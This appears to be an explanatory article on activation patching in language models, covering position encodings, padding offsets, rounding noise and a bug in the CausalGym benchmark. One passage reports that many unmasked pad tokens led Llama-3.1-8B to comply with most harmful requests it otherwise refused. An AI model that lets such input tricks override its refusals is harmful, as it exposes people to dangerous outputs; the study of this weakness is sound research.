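# Choosing counterfactuals for position in activation patching

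## Activation patching and the meanings of position

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding out which internal states of a neural network cause a given output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, replaces some of its internal states with states saved from a run on another prompt, and looks at how the output changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) describes the method as one of the central tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms trained networks carry out. What a patch can show depends on how the two prompts differ. To test whether a model uses a word's position, a researcher needs two runs that differ only in position. This is hard to arrange, partly because "position" can mean at least five things.

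### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may be two or more. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers as a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A token's state after layer 5 is its starting vector plus everything the first five layers added to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

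Each layer has a part that works on every token separately (the MLP) and a part that carries information between tokens (attention). An attention head computes three vectors from the state at each token: a query, a key and a value. The score between token $i$ and token $j$ is the product of one's query and the other's key, scaled by the head's dimension $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

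The head converts the scores for token $i$ into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at token $i$. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head takes information from, while the values determine what that information is. In models that generate text, a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the state at a token can't depend on words to its right. This matters for the worked example below.

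The numbers $i$ and $j$ only label the vectors in this formula and do not enter the calculation. As Li (2026) notes in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shuffling the input of plain attention shuffles its output in the same way. The causal mask provides some information about direction but not a fine measure of distance, so designers usually add position information by other means.

### One patch, step by step

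The usual example comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris". The receiving prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". (Papers also call such prompts clean and corrupted, or source and base.) The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its internal states.
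2. Run it on the receiving prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the receiving prompt again, but at one chosen layer and token overwrite the state with the saved one. The later layers then continue from the altered state.

Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of the places where a copied state moves the answer towards "Paris".

To score each patch, Zhang and Nanda take the logit of the source answer minus the logit of the receiving answer, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Writing LD for this logit difference, the normalised effect is

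$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{receiving}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{receiving}}}$$

The denominator is the total effect, the change in logit difference from replacing the whole receiving prompt with the source prompt. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the receiving prompt and 4 on the source prompt, so the total effect is 7. A patch that raises the difference to 0.5 has changed it by 3.5 and scores 3.5/7 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it raised the logit difference in favour of "Paris" to its value on the source prompt.

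A difference of two logits cancels anything that raises both answers equally, such as a head that promotes city names in general. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the score can rise either because the "Paris" logit rose or because the "Rome" logit fell, and a patch that merely damages the model will often lower the "Rome" logit. They advise checking the two logits separately. The normalisation also needs two prompts with different answers, which is awkward for studies of position because moving a word often leaves the right answer unchanged.

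A low score can also be misread, because patching a state that matters may leave the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lay elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda give a case where that inference fails. If a component C works only when both A and B supply the right input, copying A alone from the working run into the failing run restores nothing, although C depends on A. Patching A in the opposite direction does reveal its role, because spoiling either input is enough to break C. If either A or B suffices, copying A into the failing run restores the behaviour, but spoiling A alone in the working run changes nothing. In their terms, copying from the working run tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying into the working run tests whether it is necessary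 to keep it.

The effect of one patch can also change when other states change. Kadu and colleagues prove for idealised connections that patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites. They measured one such interaction in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still widely used in interpretability research, and found that it was slight. Changing an upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, a result they treat as exploratory.

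### Patching and ablation

Ablation is an older and less precise method than patching. The researcher overwrites a state with zeros or with its average over a dataset, rather than copying one from another prompt, and observes how the model's behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with the Colosseum prompt. The model's states represent at once that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Zeroing a state disturbs all of this information. Copying from a sentence about the Louvre changes the landmark and keeps the rest, while copying from an Italian version changes the language.

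Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also prefer states from another prompt, citing the argument that zeros and averages push a model too far from states it could reach. The objection is simpler for position, because zeroing the whole state at the fourth token removes the word there along with anything the state held about being fourth. If the output then collapses, we can tell that the state mattered, but not which part of it.

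### Five things called position

If each word and the comma in "Yesterday, Anna thanked Ben" take one token, the program that runs the model puts "Ben" in column 4 of the token array, counting from zero. This is its tensor column. The column affects the model's arithmetic only by fixing which tokens count as earlier. The model encodes a token's place from a separate number, the position ID. The two numbers normally match, but a program can make them differ.

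The distance between two tokens is the difference between their IDs, here two steps from "Anna" to "Ben". "Ben" also has an order index, since it is the second name in the sentence whatever its ID. Finally it has a grammatical role, as the object of "thanked". Each of these properties of "Ben" can change while the other four stay fixed:

| Input | Column | Position ID | Distance from "Anna" | Order among names | Role |
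|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday, Anna thanked Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | second | object |
| Same text after two pad tokens, with IDs that skip them | **6** | 4 | 2 | second | object |
| Same text, with IDs that start at 10 | 4 | **14** | 2 | second | object |
| Yesterday Anna warmly thanked Ben | 4 | 4 | **3** | second | object |
| Carl, Anna thanked Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | **third** | object |
| Yesterday, Anna said Ben left | 4 | 4 | 2 | second | **subject** |

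Pad tokens are dummy tokens that bring prompts in a batch to equal length, and whether the position IDs skip them depends on the code. The padded and renumbered inputs keep every word the same, but the inputs in the last three rows change distance, order or role by changing the text, so any difference in the model's output could come from the new wording.

More natural edits tend to change several properties at once. Swapping the names to get "Yesterday, Ben thanked Anna" changes the column, ID, order index and role of "Ben". Adding words at the front changes fewer of these. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, compare "The cat chased the dog" with "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". Every original word has a higher ID in the longer sentence, but the distance from "cat" to "dog" is the same and the meaning has barely changed. They use the pair to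 explain why a model might do better to encode distances than absolute positions.

### How position enters the arithmetic

The two schemes that matter most here treat position IDs quite differently. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions. Training produces a table with one vector for each ID up to some maximum, and the model adds the matching row to the token's own vector before the first layer:

$$h_i = e(x_i) + p_i$$

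Here $e(x_i)$ is the vector for the token $x_i$, and $p_i$ is row $i$ of the table. The model adds the two before the first layer, so the first-layer query is $(e(x_i) + p_i)W_Q$, ignoring the model's rescaling of its states, where $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix. The key has the same form. Multiplying query by key gives four terms, which Dufter and colleagues sort into word with word, word with position (twice), and position with position. In patching, copying an early state from a token with position ID 5 therefore also copies row 5 of the table.

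Rotary positions, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, put nothing into the token vectors. The model instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position ID. In two dimensions, write $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$. A query $q$ at ID $m$ turns into $R(m\theta)\,q$, and a key $k$ at ID $n$ turns into $R(n\theta)\,k$, where $\theta$ is a fixed angle per step. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so in the product of the two vectors most of the turning cancels:

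$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^\top \big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) = q^\top R(-m\theta)\,R(n\theta)\,k = q^\top R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

For given query and key vectors, the dot product depends on position only through the difference $n-m$. A real head splits its dimensions into many pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, but the same is true of every pair. IDs 4 and 2 therefore give the same product as IDs 14 and 12. Starting the IDs at 10 instead of 0 should not change the attention scores of a purely rotary model, but in GPT-2 it gives every token a different row of the position embedding table.

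A rotary model still contains absolute positions. Li stresses that a single rotated query depends on $m$, and that the absolute angle disappears only in the query-key product. So it matters whether an experimenter copies an activation before or after rotation. A residual-stream state contains no row from a position-embedding table, and the receiving run rotates any query and key it computes from that state by the receiving token's angle, but a key copied after rotation keeps the angle of its original position.

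Rotary positions are now the more common choice in openly documented models. Li's survey lists Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen3 as examples. Some models use other schemes, and Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding in its attention. GPT-2 small, which doesn't use rotary positions, is still often used for patching. The patching literature therefore includes results from both kinds of model, and a finding about position in one kind may not hold in the other.

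### When one name takes two tokens

Suppose an experimenter wants to know where a model keeps the city in the sentence "Today Anna lives in Rome and speaks", which should continue with "Italian". The source prompt is "Today Zelda lives in Paris and speaks", which should continue with "French". The person's name is incidental. But suppose the tokeniser leaves "Anna" whole and splits "Zelda" into "Zel" and "da":

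| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving prompt | Today | Anna | lives | in | Rome | and | speaks | |
| Source prompt | Today | Zel | da | lives | in | Paris | and | speaks |

The experimenter wants to replace the state at "Rome" with the state at "Paris" but copies column 4 to column 4, which transfers the state at "in" instead. Because of the causal mask, that state depends only on the words up to "in", so it contains no information about Paris at any layer.

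Such a patch may well have a nonzero score. At an early layer it erases "Rome", which removes the information that made "Italian" more likely than "French". With the invented scores used earlier, the logit difference (now "French" minus "Italian") could rise from −3 to about 0. That is 3 points out of a total effect of 7, or a score of 0.43. On a plot, the patched state would appear to carry almost half of the information about the city. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive, and here a split name is enough to produce it.

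Copying column 5 of the source prompt to column 4 of the receiving prompt matches the words but does not undo the shift, because every word after the name has a position ID one higher in the source prompt. In a model with learned absolute positions, the early state at "Paris" includes row 5 of the position embedding table where the receiving prompt would have row 4, so the patch changes both the city and the position. In a rotary model, the state contains no such row, but the model computed it with "Today" five steps back, while "Today" is only four steps back from "Rome".

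Ordinary software may not catch the mistake. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) lists the patching code of an open-source interpretability library. The library's standard function for the residual stream copies the saved state at index `pos` over the state at the same `pos`, and takes the range of positions from the receiving prompt. With the pair above, it would run through columns 0 to 6 without an error. The documentation does mention that equal token counts help "a lot".

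### Why researchers replace tokens with others of the same length

The simplest solution is to use only prompt pairs in which the replacement has as many tokens as the original. Zhang and Nanda call this symmetric token replacement and recommend it wherever possible. Each index then refers to matching words in both prompts, and the altered prompt is still an ordinary sentence with its own answer, which is needed to compute the logit difference.

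Zhang and Nanda mainly compare token replacement with adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Noise never changes the prompt's length, but it can disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with the task. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "John and Mary went to the store. John gave milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the answer to the output. On unaltered prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the names' roles. With noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda suggest noise as an alternative when tokens do not align or no similar token exists.

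Recent work still follows the rule. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models respond to drug names, swapped real names for invented ones and kept a set of prompts only if the drug names and the full prompts each had the same number of tokens in all four versions. After that filter and another for a measurable effect, 168 sets remained. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them, misspelling them or inserting irrelevant sentences. In pretrained models, they patched only the prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because patching needed aligned tokens. They left out deletions and insertions, which would have moved the surrounding words.

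Some researchers keep the pairs of unequal length and try to align their positions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matched positions by interpolating between the section headings of a fixed template. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) added pad tokens within each segment until the lengths matched, and warned that this could change the model's answer. Both methods aim to remove position as a factor rather than study it.

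Same-length replacement gets position out of the way completely. Put a new token $x'_i$ in place of $x_i$ in a model with learned absolute positions, and the difference between the two starting vectors is

$$\big(e(x_i) + p_i\big) - \big(e(x'_i) + p_i\big) = e(x_i) - e(x'_i)$$

With learned position embeddings, the same row of the embedding table is added in both runs, so it cancels when the runs are compared. In a rotary model, the rotation angles are also the same in both runs. This makes the design suitable for studying the word but useless for studying its position. For example, a head may attend to the previous token whatever that token is. Its attention weights are then identical in the two runs, so copying them from one run to the other changes nothing. The head scores zero even if the model could not do the task without it, because the chosen prompts do not vary position.

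Order index is a partial exception. In the milk example, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary". No token moved, but the correct answer changed from "Mary", the second name in the sentence, to "John", the first. They accept that a patch between these prompts may trace either the answer's name or its position. When they instead changed the two opening names but not their positions, almost every technique they tried identified all three name movers, most of which they had missed with the earlier replacement. So a same-length replacement can change which name in the order is correct, though in this case only by also changing the name itself. It cannot change a token's column, position ID or distance from any other token.

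## How offsets and pad tokens change the input

An offset is the simplest way to change position IDs without changing the text. It adds the same number $k$ to every ID. The distances between words stay the same, so a model that uses only distances should produce the same output.

### Adding a constant to every ID

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) added an offset $k$ to the position IDs in 11 models with learned absolute positions. This changes a token's starting vector from $e(x_i) + p_i$ to $e(x_i) + p_{i+k}$. Changing the IDs directly avoids placing other text before the sentence, which would also raise its IDs but would itself affect the model's predictions.

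One of their tests used BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. As the offset grew, scores fell sharply in GPT-2, OPT and BART but not in RoBERTa. GPT-2 and OPT, which predict text from left to right, did worst. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability at offset $k = 0$.

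These results come from a fairly mild version of the test. The researchers first shifted everything, including the opening special token, and all the models did badly. With $k = 100$, they then left the opening token at position ID 1 and numbered the rest from 102, which improved performance significantly in every model. Adding a second special token before the sentence improved it further, so they kept both changes. Moving the opening token from its usual position therefore seems to cause a good part of the drop in performance. But if that token stays in place, the change is no longer a pure offset, because every word is 100 positions further from it.

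An offset can lower or raise a model's accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters on six standard language tasks. Accuracy usually fell, and it fell more in larger models, but the largest model had its highest accuracy on one paraphrase task at an offset of $k = 300$. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an unnoticed offset shifts a patching score in a particular direction.

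In their code example, GPT-2 medium completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at the usual position IDs and with "the" after a shift. The shifted input also contains two special tokens that the first input lacks, so the example is only an illustration. They also found that offsets changed how far back GPT-2's heads attended in every layer, which is more useful for patching. Offsets therefore alter the internal states that patching copies, as well as the final answer.

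One reason models handle unfamiliar position IDs so badly is uneven training. In *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) point out that training on short texts updates the first rows of the position table far more often than the later ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model would need to see words in every position to learn that only distances matter, and natural text rarely provides this. They left out models with relative position schemes because shifting every position by the same amount does not change what those models compute. For rotary models, this follows from the cancellation in the previous section.

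### Left and right padding

Most experimenters who introduce an offset do so by accident, through padding. When a program pads the shorter prompts in a batch, it supplies a mask that keeps the model from attending to the pad tokens. Left padding puts the pad tokens before the text, and right padding puts them after it.

Suppose "Anna lives in Rome" takes four tokens. A program can number them by tensor column or by their order among the real tokens:

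| Padding | IDs by column | IDs by order |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to width 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Left, to width 10 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Right, to width 6 or 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

A text of $L$ tokens with left padding to width $T$ gets the column numbers $T-L, \ldots, T-1$ as its position IDs. Going from width 6 to width 10 adds 4 to every ID, so "Rome" enters GPT-2 as $e(\text{Rome}) + p_5$ at width 6 and as $e(\text{Rome}) + p_9$ at width 10. The mask can't prevent this, because the altered vectors belong to real words. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) notes that giving the pads a vector of zeros doesn't help either. In a rotary model, the distance from "Anna" to "Rome" is 3 at both widths ($5 - 2$ and $9 - 6$), so the attention scores stay the same.

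Hugging Face, whose software library many researchers use to run language models, advises right padding for GPT-2 for this reason. Left padding is still popular because it puts the last token of every prompt in the last column, where the program reads the next-token prediction. It is safe in GPT-2 only if the program computes the position IDs from the attention mask.

The Hugging Face library did not always do that. According to *Batch generation with GPT2*, an undated thread on the company's forum, two pads followed by "a b c" used to get position IDs 0 to 4, although the three real tokens should have had 0, 1 and 2. The developers fixed this in `generate()`, the function that generates text. Another user there pointed out that GPT-2's model code still did not use the mask when a program called it directly. Patching code usually calls the model directly, so experimenters should print the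 position IDs to check them.

The effect can be easy to see. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, on the same forum, wangkuiyi reported that GPT-2 continued the sentence "Hello, my dog is cute" with a sensible remark about a puppy. With four masked pads on the left, it repeated "hello" ten times. The person who replied attributed the difference to the position IDs.

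Right padding leaves positions unchanged only for the words before the pads. When a padded passage sits inside a longer prompt, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* also requires later tokens to keep their position IDs. Padding each segment of a prompt to a common length, as *From Reasoning to Answer* did, shifts every later segment unless the program skips the pads when it assigns position IDs.

### How often padding changes an answer

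In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured the effect in 180 text classifiers, which they trained from scratch across four designs, three sizes, five datasets and three random seeds. Two of the designs used BERT with right padding, and two used GPT-2 with left padding and position IDs taken from the columns. They ran each trained model twice on the same texts, once with every batch padded to a fixed maximum width and once with each batch padded only to the length of its longest text. Each batch contained the same texts in both runs.

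They ran the same comparison on two pretrained rotary models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT, after fine-tuning them as classifiers:

| Model | Padding | Positions | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, both designs | left | learned absolute | 35,591 of 176,778 (20.1%) |
| BERT, both designs | right | learned absolute | 0 of 176,778 |
| Qwen3 | left | rotary | 0 of 29,463 |
| ModernBERT | right | rotary | 0 of 29,463 |

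Learned absolute positions did no harm in BERT, where the words kept their position IDs, and left padding did no harm in Qwen3, a rotary model. Only left padding combined with a learned position table indexed by column caused any changes. The models also differ in architecture and training, though, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the position IDs were responsible.

Two other results fit that explanation. Kasa and colleagues trained a classifier with no position encoding, and its labels stayed the same for all 256 texts when the width changed. In a smaller GPT-2 comparison, 19 of 192 labels changed with batches of eight texts and 3 of 192 with batches of 256. A large batch is more likely to contain a long text, so its width is closer to the fixed maximum and the offset is smaller.

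Patching usually tracks logits, so labels are a crude measure for it. Class scores can change a lot even when the label stays the same. Among texts that kept their label, the largest change in any class score averaged 5.09 in the small GPT-2 classifiers and 20.84 in the large ones. Some of these classifiers add up log-probabilities over a whole text, so the numbers would be smaller for a single next-token logit.

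Even when the leading class was at least 4 logits ahead, the change in padding altered 363 of 120,751 decisions. At the same margin, lowering numerical precision and moving from GPU to CPU altered none in 3.65 million comparisons.

### Removing the effect and restoring it

Kasa and colleagues tested whether the IDs were the cause by taking GPT-2 classifiers trained with column numbering and, at test time only, numbering the real tokens from zero. The average rates of label change in the two designs fell from 16.25% and 17.37% to zero.

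This can lower accuracy by up to 9.88 percentage points, even though it looks like a complete fix. The drawback was worse in public GPT-2 models fine-tuned as classifiers. Under column numbering, padding changed 11,780 of 29,463 labels (40%). With numbering from zero at test time only, padding changed just one label, but five of the 15 models now gave the same answer to every text, which made them perfectly stable but useless.

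Numbering from zero works only if training used the same rule, because the vectors in a position table are learned and the later layers learn to use the ones they receive. Suppose training pads every text on the left to width 128. A text of 20 tokens then gets IDs 108 to 127. Numbering it from zero at test time gives it IDs 0 to 19, which in training went to real words only in much longer texts. The model therefore gets position vectors that it did not learn to use with short texts.

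The matching rule depends on how a particular model was trained. A reply in *Batch generation with GPT2* recommends right padding in training and left padding for generation. The real tokens still start at position zero in both cases, because `generate()` skips the pads when it numbers the tokens.

Kasa and colleagues then trained new GPT-2 classifiers with order numbering. When they tested these models with order numbering too, changing the width changed 0 of 25,986 labels. When they switched the same models to column numbering, it changed 5,769 (22.2%). This is strong evidence that the IDs cause the effect, since the trained weights and the texts were the same in both tests. The second result also shows that the test could detect changes. The exact rate matters less, because the models had not been trained with column numbering.

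Consistent numbering from zero was almost as accurate as consistent column numbering in one GPT-2 design and slightly more accurate in the other. Its average accuracy was 0.15 points lower in the first and 0.32 points higher in the second.

The researchers accept a proposed fix only if padding no longer changes the labels, the model still classifies well without giving every text the same answer, and a version built to be sensitive to padding still shows the changes. These checks also make sense in patching. If correcting the IDs makes the offset effect vanish, it is worth checking that the model can still do the task.

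### When padding width cannot matter

Kasa and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the width of the padding makes no difference. Suppose a program pads the same text on the left to two widths, so that every real token moves by $s$ columns. In exact arithmetic the logits are identical if five conditions hold:

1. Every use of position is unaffected by a common shift. Write $\Phi(i,j)$ for whatever position contributes to the interaction between tokens $i$ and $j$. The condition is $\Phi(i+s, j+s) = \Phi(i,j)$. Rotary positions meet it because they depend only on $j - i$. Numbering by order meets it too, because the IDs never move. A learned table indexed by column does not, since $p_5$ and $p_9$ are different vectors.
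2. The mask keeps pads out of every attention step and every average over tokens. Otherwise the pads act as extra input, and a wider tensor contains more of it.
3. The program reads the answer from the same real token at both widths. The last column is a safe choice under left padding, but under right padding it may hold a pad.
4. Any stored keys and values use the same numbering as new tokens. Suppose a rotary model has stored "Anna lives in Rome" under the column IDs 2 to 5, and the program then numbers the next token 4 by order. "Rome" has ID 5, so the model treats the new word as standing one step before "Rome" instead of one step after it.
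5. Nothing else depends on the column. An attention scheme that divides the tensor into fixed blocks would break this condition, because extra pads could push two neighbouring words into different blocks.

The proof goes through the model layer by layer. The word vectors are the same at both widths, and the first condition ensures that everything position adds to the calculation is the same too. The second and fifth conditions ensure that each layer combines the same real-token states in the same way. So if the states entering a layer are identical, the states leaving it are also identical, through the last layer. The third and fourth conditions cover how the answer is read and how stored states are used.

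Unmasked pad tokens can have large effects even in rotary models. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately left up to 128 pads unmasked before prompts to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The models' internal states changed, most of all in the older Llama models and the smaller Qwen models. All three families use rotary positions, so the shift in position alone should not have caused this. With fewer than 32 pads, Llama-3.1-8B refused most harmful requests, but with 128 it complied with 77.5% of them.

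Reading the wrong column can also look like a padding effect. When Kasa and colleagues made a GPT-2 classifier always read the first column, switching between left and right padding changed all 64 labels they tested. Correcting the position IDs would not have fixed this error.

The theorem's conditions guarantee identical outputs, but a model that violates one of them may still give the same answer. With a learned table indexed by column, the two widths give the model different inputs, so the outputs are not guaranteed to match.

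### Offsets in a patching experiment

An offset can enter a patching experiment even when both prompts have the same number of tokens. Suppose an experimenter runs all the source prompts in one batch and all the receiving prompts in another, and the software pads each batch on the left to its own longest prompt. The source prompt is "Today Carl lives in Paris and speaks" and the receiving prompt is "Today Anna lives in Rome and speaks", each with seven tokens. If the source batch has width 10 and the receiving batch has width 7, column numbering gives "Paris" ID 7 and "Rome" ID 4. Even if the experimenter correctly copies the state at "Paris" over the state at "Rome", an early patch in GPT-2 changes the starting vector by

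$$\big[e(\text{Paris}) - e(\text{Rome})\big] + \big[p_7 - p_4\big]$$

The first bracket is the change of city, and the second comes entirely from the padding. In a rotary model, the residual stream has no second bracket. But copying a key after rotation would break the fourth condition of the theorem, because the key would keep the angle for ID 7. Attention from "speaks", at ID 6, would then be computed as if the city were one step ahead rather than two steps behind.

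The best solution is to start both prompts' position IDs at the same number. To check whether an offset affected an existing result, the experimenter can run the unchanged receiving text at the source prompt's offset, here with IDs 3 to 9 instead of 0 to 6. Any change in the logit difference then comes from the offset, because the text still mentions Anna and Rome. Setting the IDs directly is better than adding pads because it keeps the tensor the same shape and avoids mask errors.

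That run measures what happens when the whole prompt moves. To measure what the offset contributes to a single patch, the experimenter can save the state at "Rome" from the shifted run and copy it over the state at "Rome" in the ordinary run. Here are invented results for the four possible source runs, using the earlier logit difference of −3 on the receiving prompt and total effect of 7:

| Source of the copied state | Logit difference after the patch | Score |
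|---|---|---|
| Rome text, IDs from 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Rome text, IDs from 3 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Paris text, IDs from 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paris text, IDs from 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

An experimenter who had only the last row would report a score of 0.8 for the city. Subtracting the control's 0.2 would give 0.6, which is still too high, because the city scores 0.5 with matching IDs. The effects of the word and the offset don't necessarily add, since later layers can combine them nonlinearly. The control is therefore useful for detecting a problem but not for correcting the score. If it shows an effect, the experimenter should repeat the patch with matching IDs.

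Each offset needs its own control, because Sinha and colleagues found that performance did not fall steadily as $k$ grew. In a rotary model, the control should show no effect beyond rounding error. If the effect is larger, the likely causes are a faulty mask, mismatched stored keys or a patch at the wrong column. Real words added before the text still have an effect in rotary models, because the model attends to them.

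Prompts of different lengths are harder. Take the earlier pair in which "Zelda" has one more token than "Anna", and pad the receiving prompt on the left to width 8:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving prompt | pad | Today | Anna | lives | in | Rome | and | speaks |
| Source prompt | Today | Zel | da | lives | in | Paris | and | speaks |

"Rome" and "Paris" now share a column, so column numbering gives them the same ID. But the pad also raises every ID in the receiving prompt by one, so "Today" has ID 1 there and ID 0 in the other prompt. If the program numbers only the non-pad tokens, "Today" has ID 0 in both prompts, but "Rome" has ID 4 and "Paris" has ID 5. Neither rule can match all the IDs, because one prompt has an extra token. The offset control can measure the effect of shifting the receiving prompt by one, but it can't remove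 the extra token.

### Rounding error as a floor for small effects

Batching can change a model's output even when every position ID is correct, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they are added. Many researchers run models in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Adding 0.05 to 16 gives 16 after rounding, and adding another 0.05 still gives 16. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.1, and 16 plus 0.1 rounds to 16.125.

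Batch size affects that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that software libraries choose how to split up their sums according to the shape of the matrices. A given shape gives the same result every time, so an experimenter who repeats an identical run will see no variation and may wrongly conclude that there is no rounding error.

*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measured the effect of batching by running Qwen3-4B in bf16 on 225 multiple-choice questions, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of eight. The scores of the answer options moved by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. Repeated runs with the same batch size were identical. The researchers treated any difference of up to three questions in their 229-question benchmark as noise.

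In the example above, the total effect is 7, so an error of 0.25 in a logit difference would change the patching score by 0.25/7, or about 0.04. An error of 1.75 would change it by 0.25. The same error changes the score more when the total effect is smaller. If rounding can move each logit by up to $\epsilon$, it can move the difference between two logits by up to $2\epsilon$.

The states that patching copies contain similar errors. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) padded all prompts to 128 tokens and changed only the batch size. In bf16, the state at the last prompt token typically moved by about 1% of its length in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and by about half that in Gemma-3-4B. The errors had no consistent direction and barely grew from layer to layer. In fp16, which keeps three more binary digits, they were about an eighth as large. In 32-bit fp32, at least 99.9% of the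 Llama and Qwen states were bit-for-bit identical.

Final outputs follow the same pattern. In 226,104 fp32 comparisons by Kasa and colleagues, batch shape changed no labels and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, it moved one prediction by 56.7 percentage points, which is an extreme case. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied across batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems, the average standard deviation was about 0.0035 in bf16 and 0.0005 in fp16.

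Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that rounding error moves probabilities most in the middle of the range and hardly at all near 0 or 1. With only two possible answers, a change of 0.25 in the logit difference raises a probability of 50% to about 56%, but 99% only to about 99.2%. Scoring patches by probability therefore gives noisier results on prompts where the model is undecided.

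An experimenter can measure the noise floor of a patching experiment by copying the receiving run's own states back into it, using the same batch sizes as in the real patches. For example, if the real patches take states saved from single prompts and insert them into batches of 32, the control should too. Any effect is rounding error, since the text and the IDs are unchanged. Running everything in fp32 with one batch size should make this floor very low.

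A floor measured on short prompts may be too low for long ones. Kasa and colleagues cut the same film reviews to different lengths and compared batches of 1 and 32 in bf16. The largest change in a class score rose from 0.41 at 32 tokens to 1.53 at 256. Their classifier adds up a score for every token, and differences can build up in the same way in experiments that sum log-probabilities over a long answer.

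## Swapped token positions in the CausalGym benchmark

A patch can go wrong even when every position ID is correct, because the program may use a position from one sentence to look up a word in the other. This happened in CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that try to locate concepts inside language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that CausalGym's released code swaps the two sentences' token positions when it passes them to its interventions. The code still runs and produces plausible scores. The swap changes nothing on ten of the 29 tasks, but on the other 19 the code often reads the wrong word.

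### How CausalGym compares methods

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) generated pairs of grammatical sentence openings that require different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". An intervention on the first opening succeeds if it uses states from the second to make the model prefer "are". The models come from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data.

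The score is the change in the log odds of the source answer over the receiving answer. Suppose the model gives "is" 60% and "are" 20%, and a patch reverses these numbers. The odds of "are" over "is" rise from 1/3 to 3, so the score is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The earlier examples used this same change in logit difference but divided it by the total effect.

The benchmark ranks methods that copy only one direction of a state. If $h_r$ is the state in the receiving run, $h_s$ the state in the source run and $a$ a vector of length one, the patched state is

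$$h_r + \big((h_s - h_r)^\top a\big)\,a$$

The methods differ in how they choose $a$. The difference of means subtracts the average state of one class of sentences, such as those with plural subjects, from the average of the other class. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the classes apart, and its weights give the direction. PCA and k-means do not use the class labels. PCA takes the direction in which the states vary most, while k-means sorts the states into two clusters and takes the line between their centres. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $a$ so that the patched model gives the source answer, and it is the only one of these methods that learns from the model's output.

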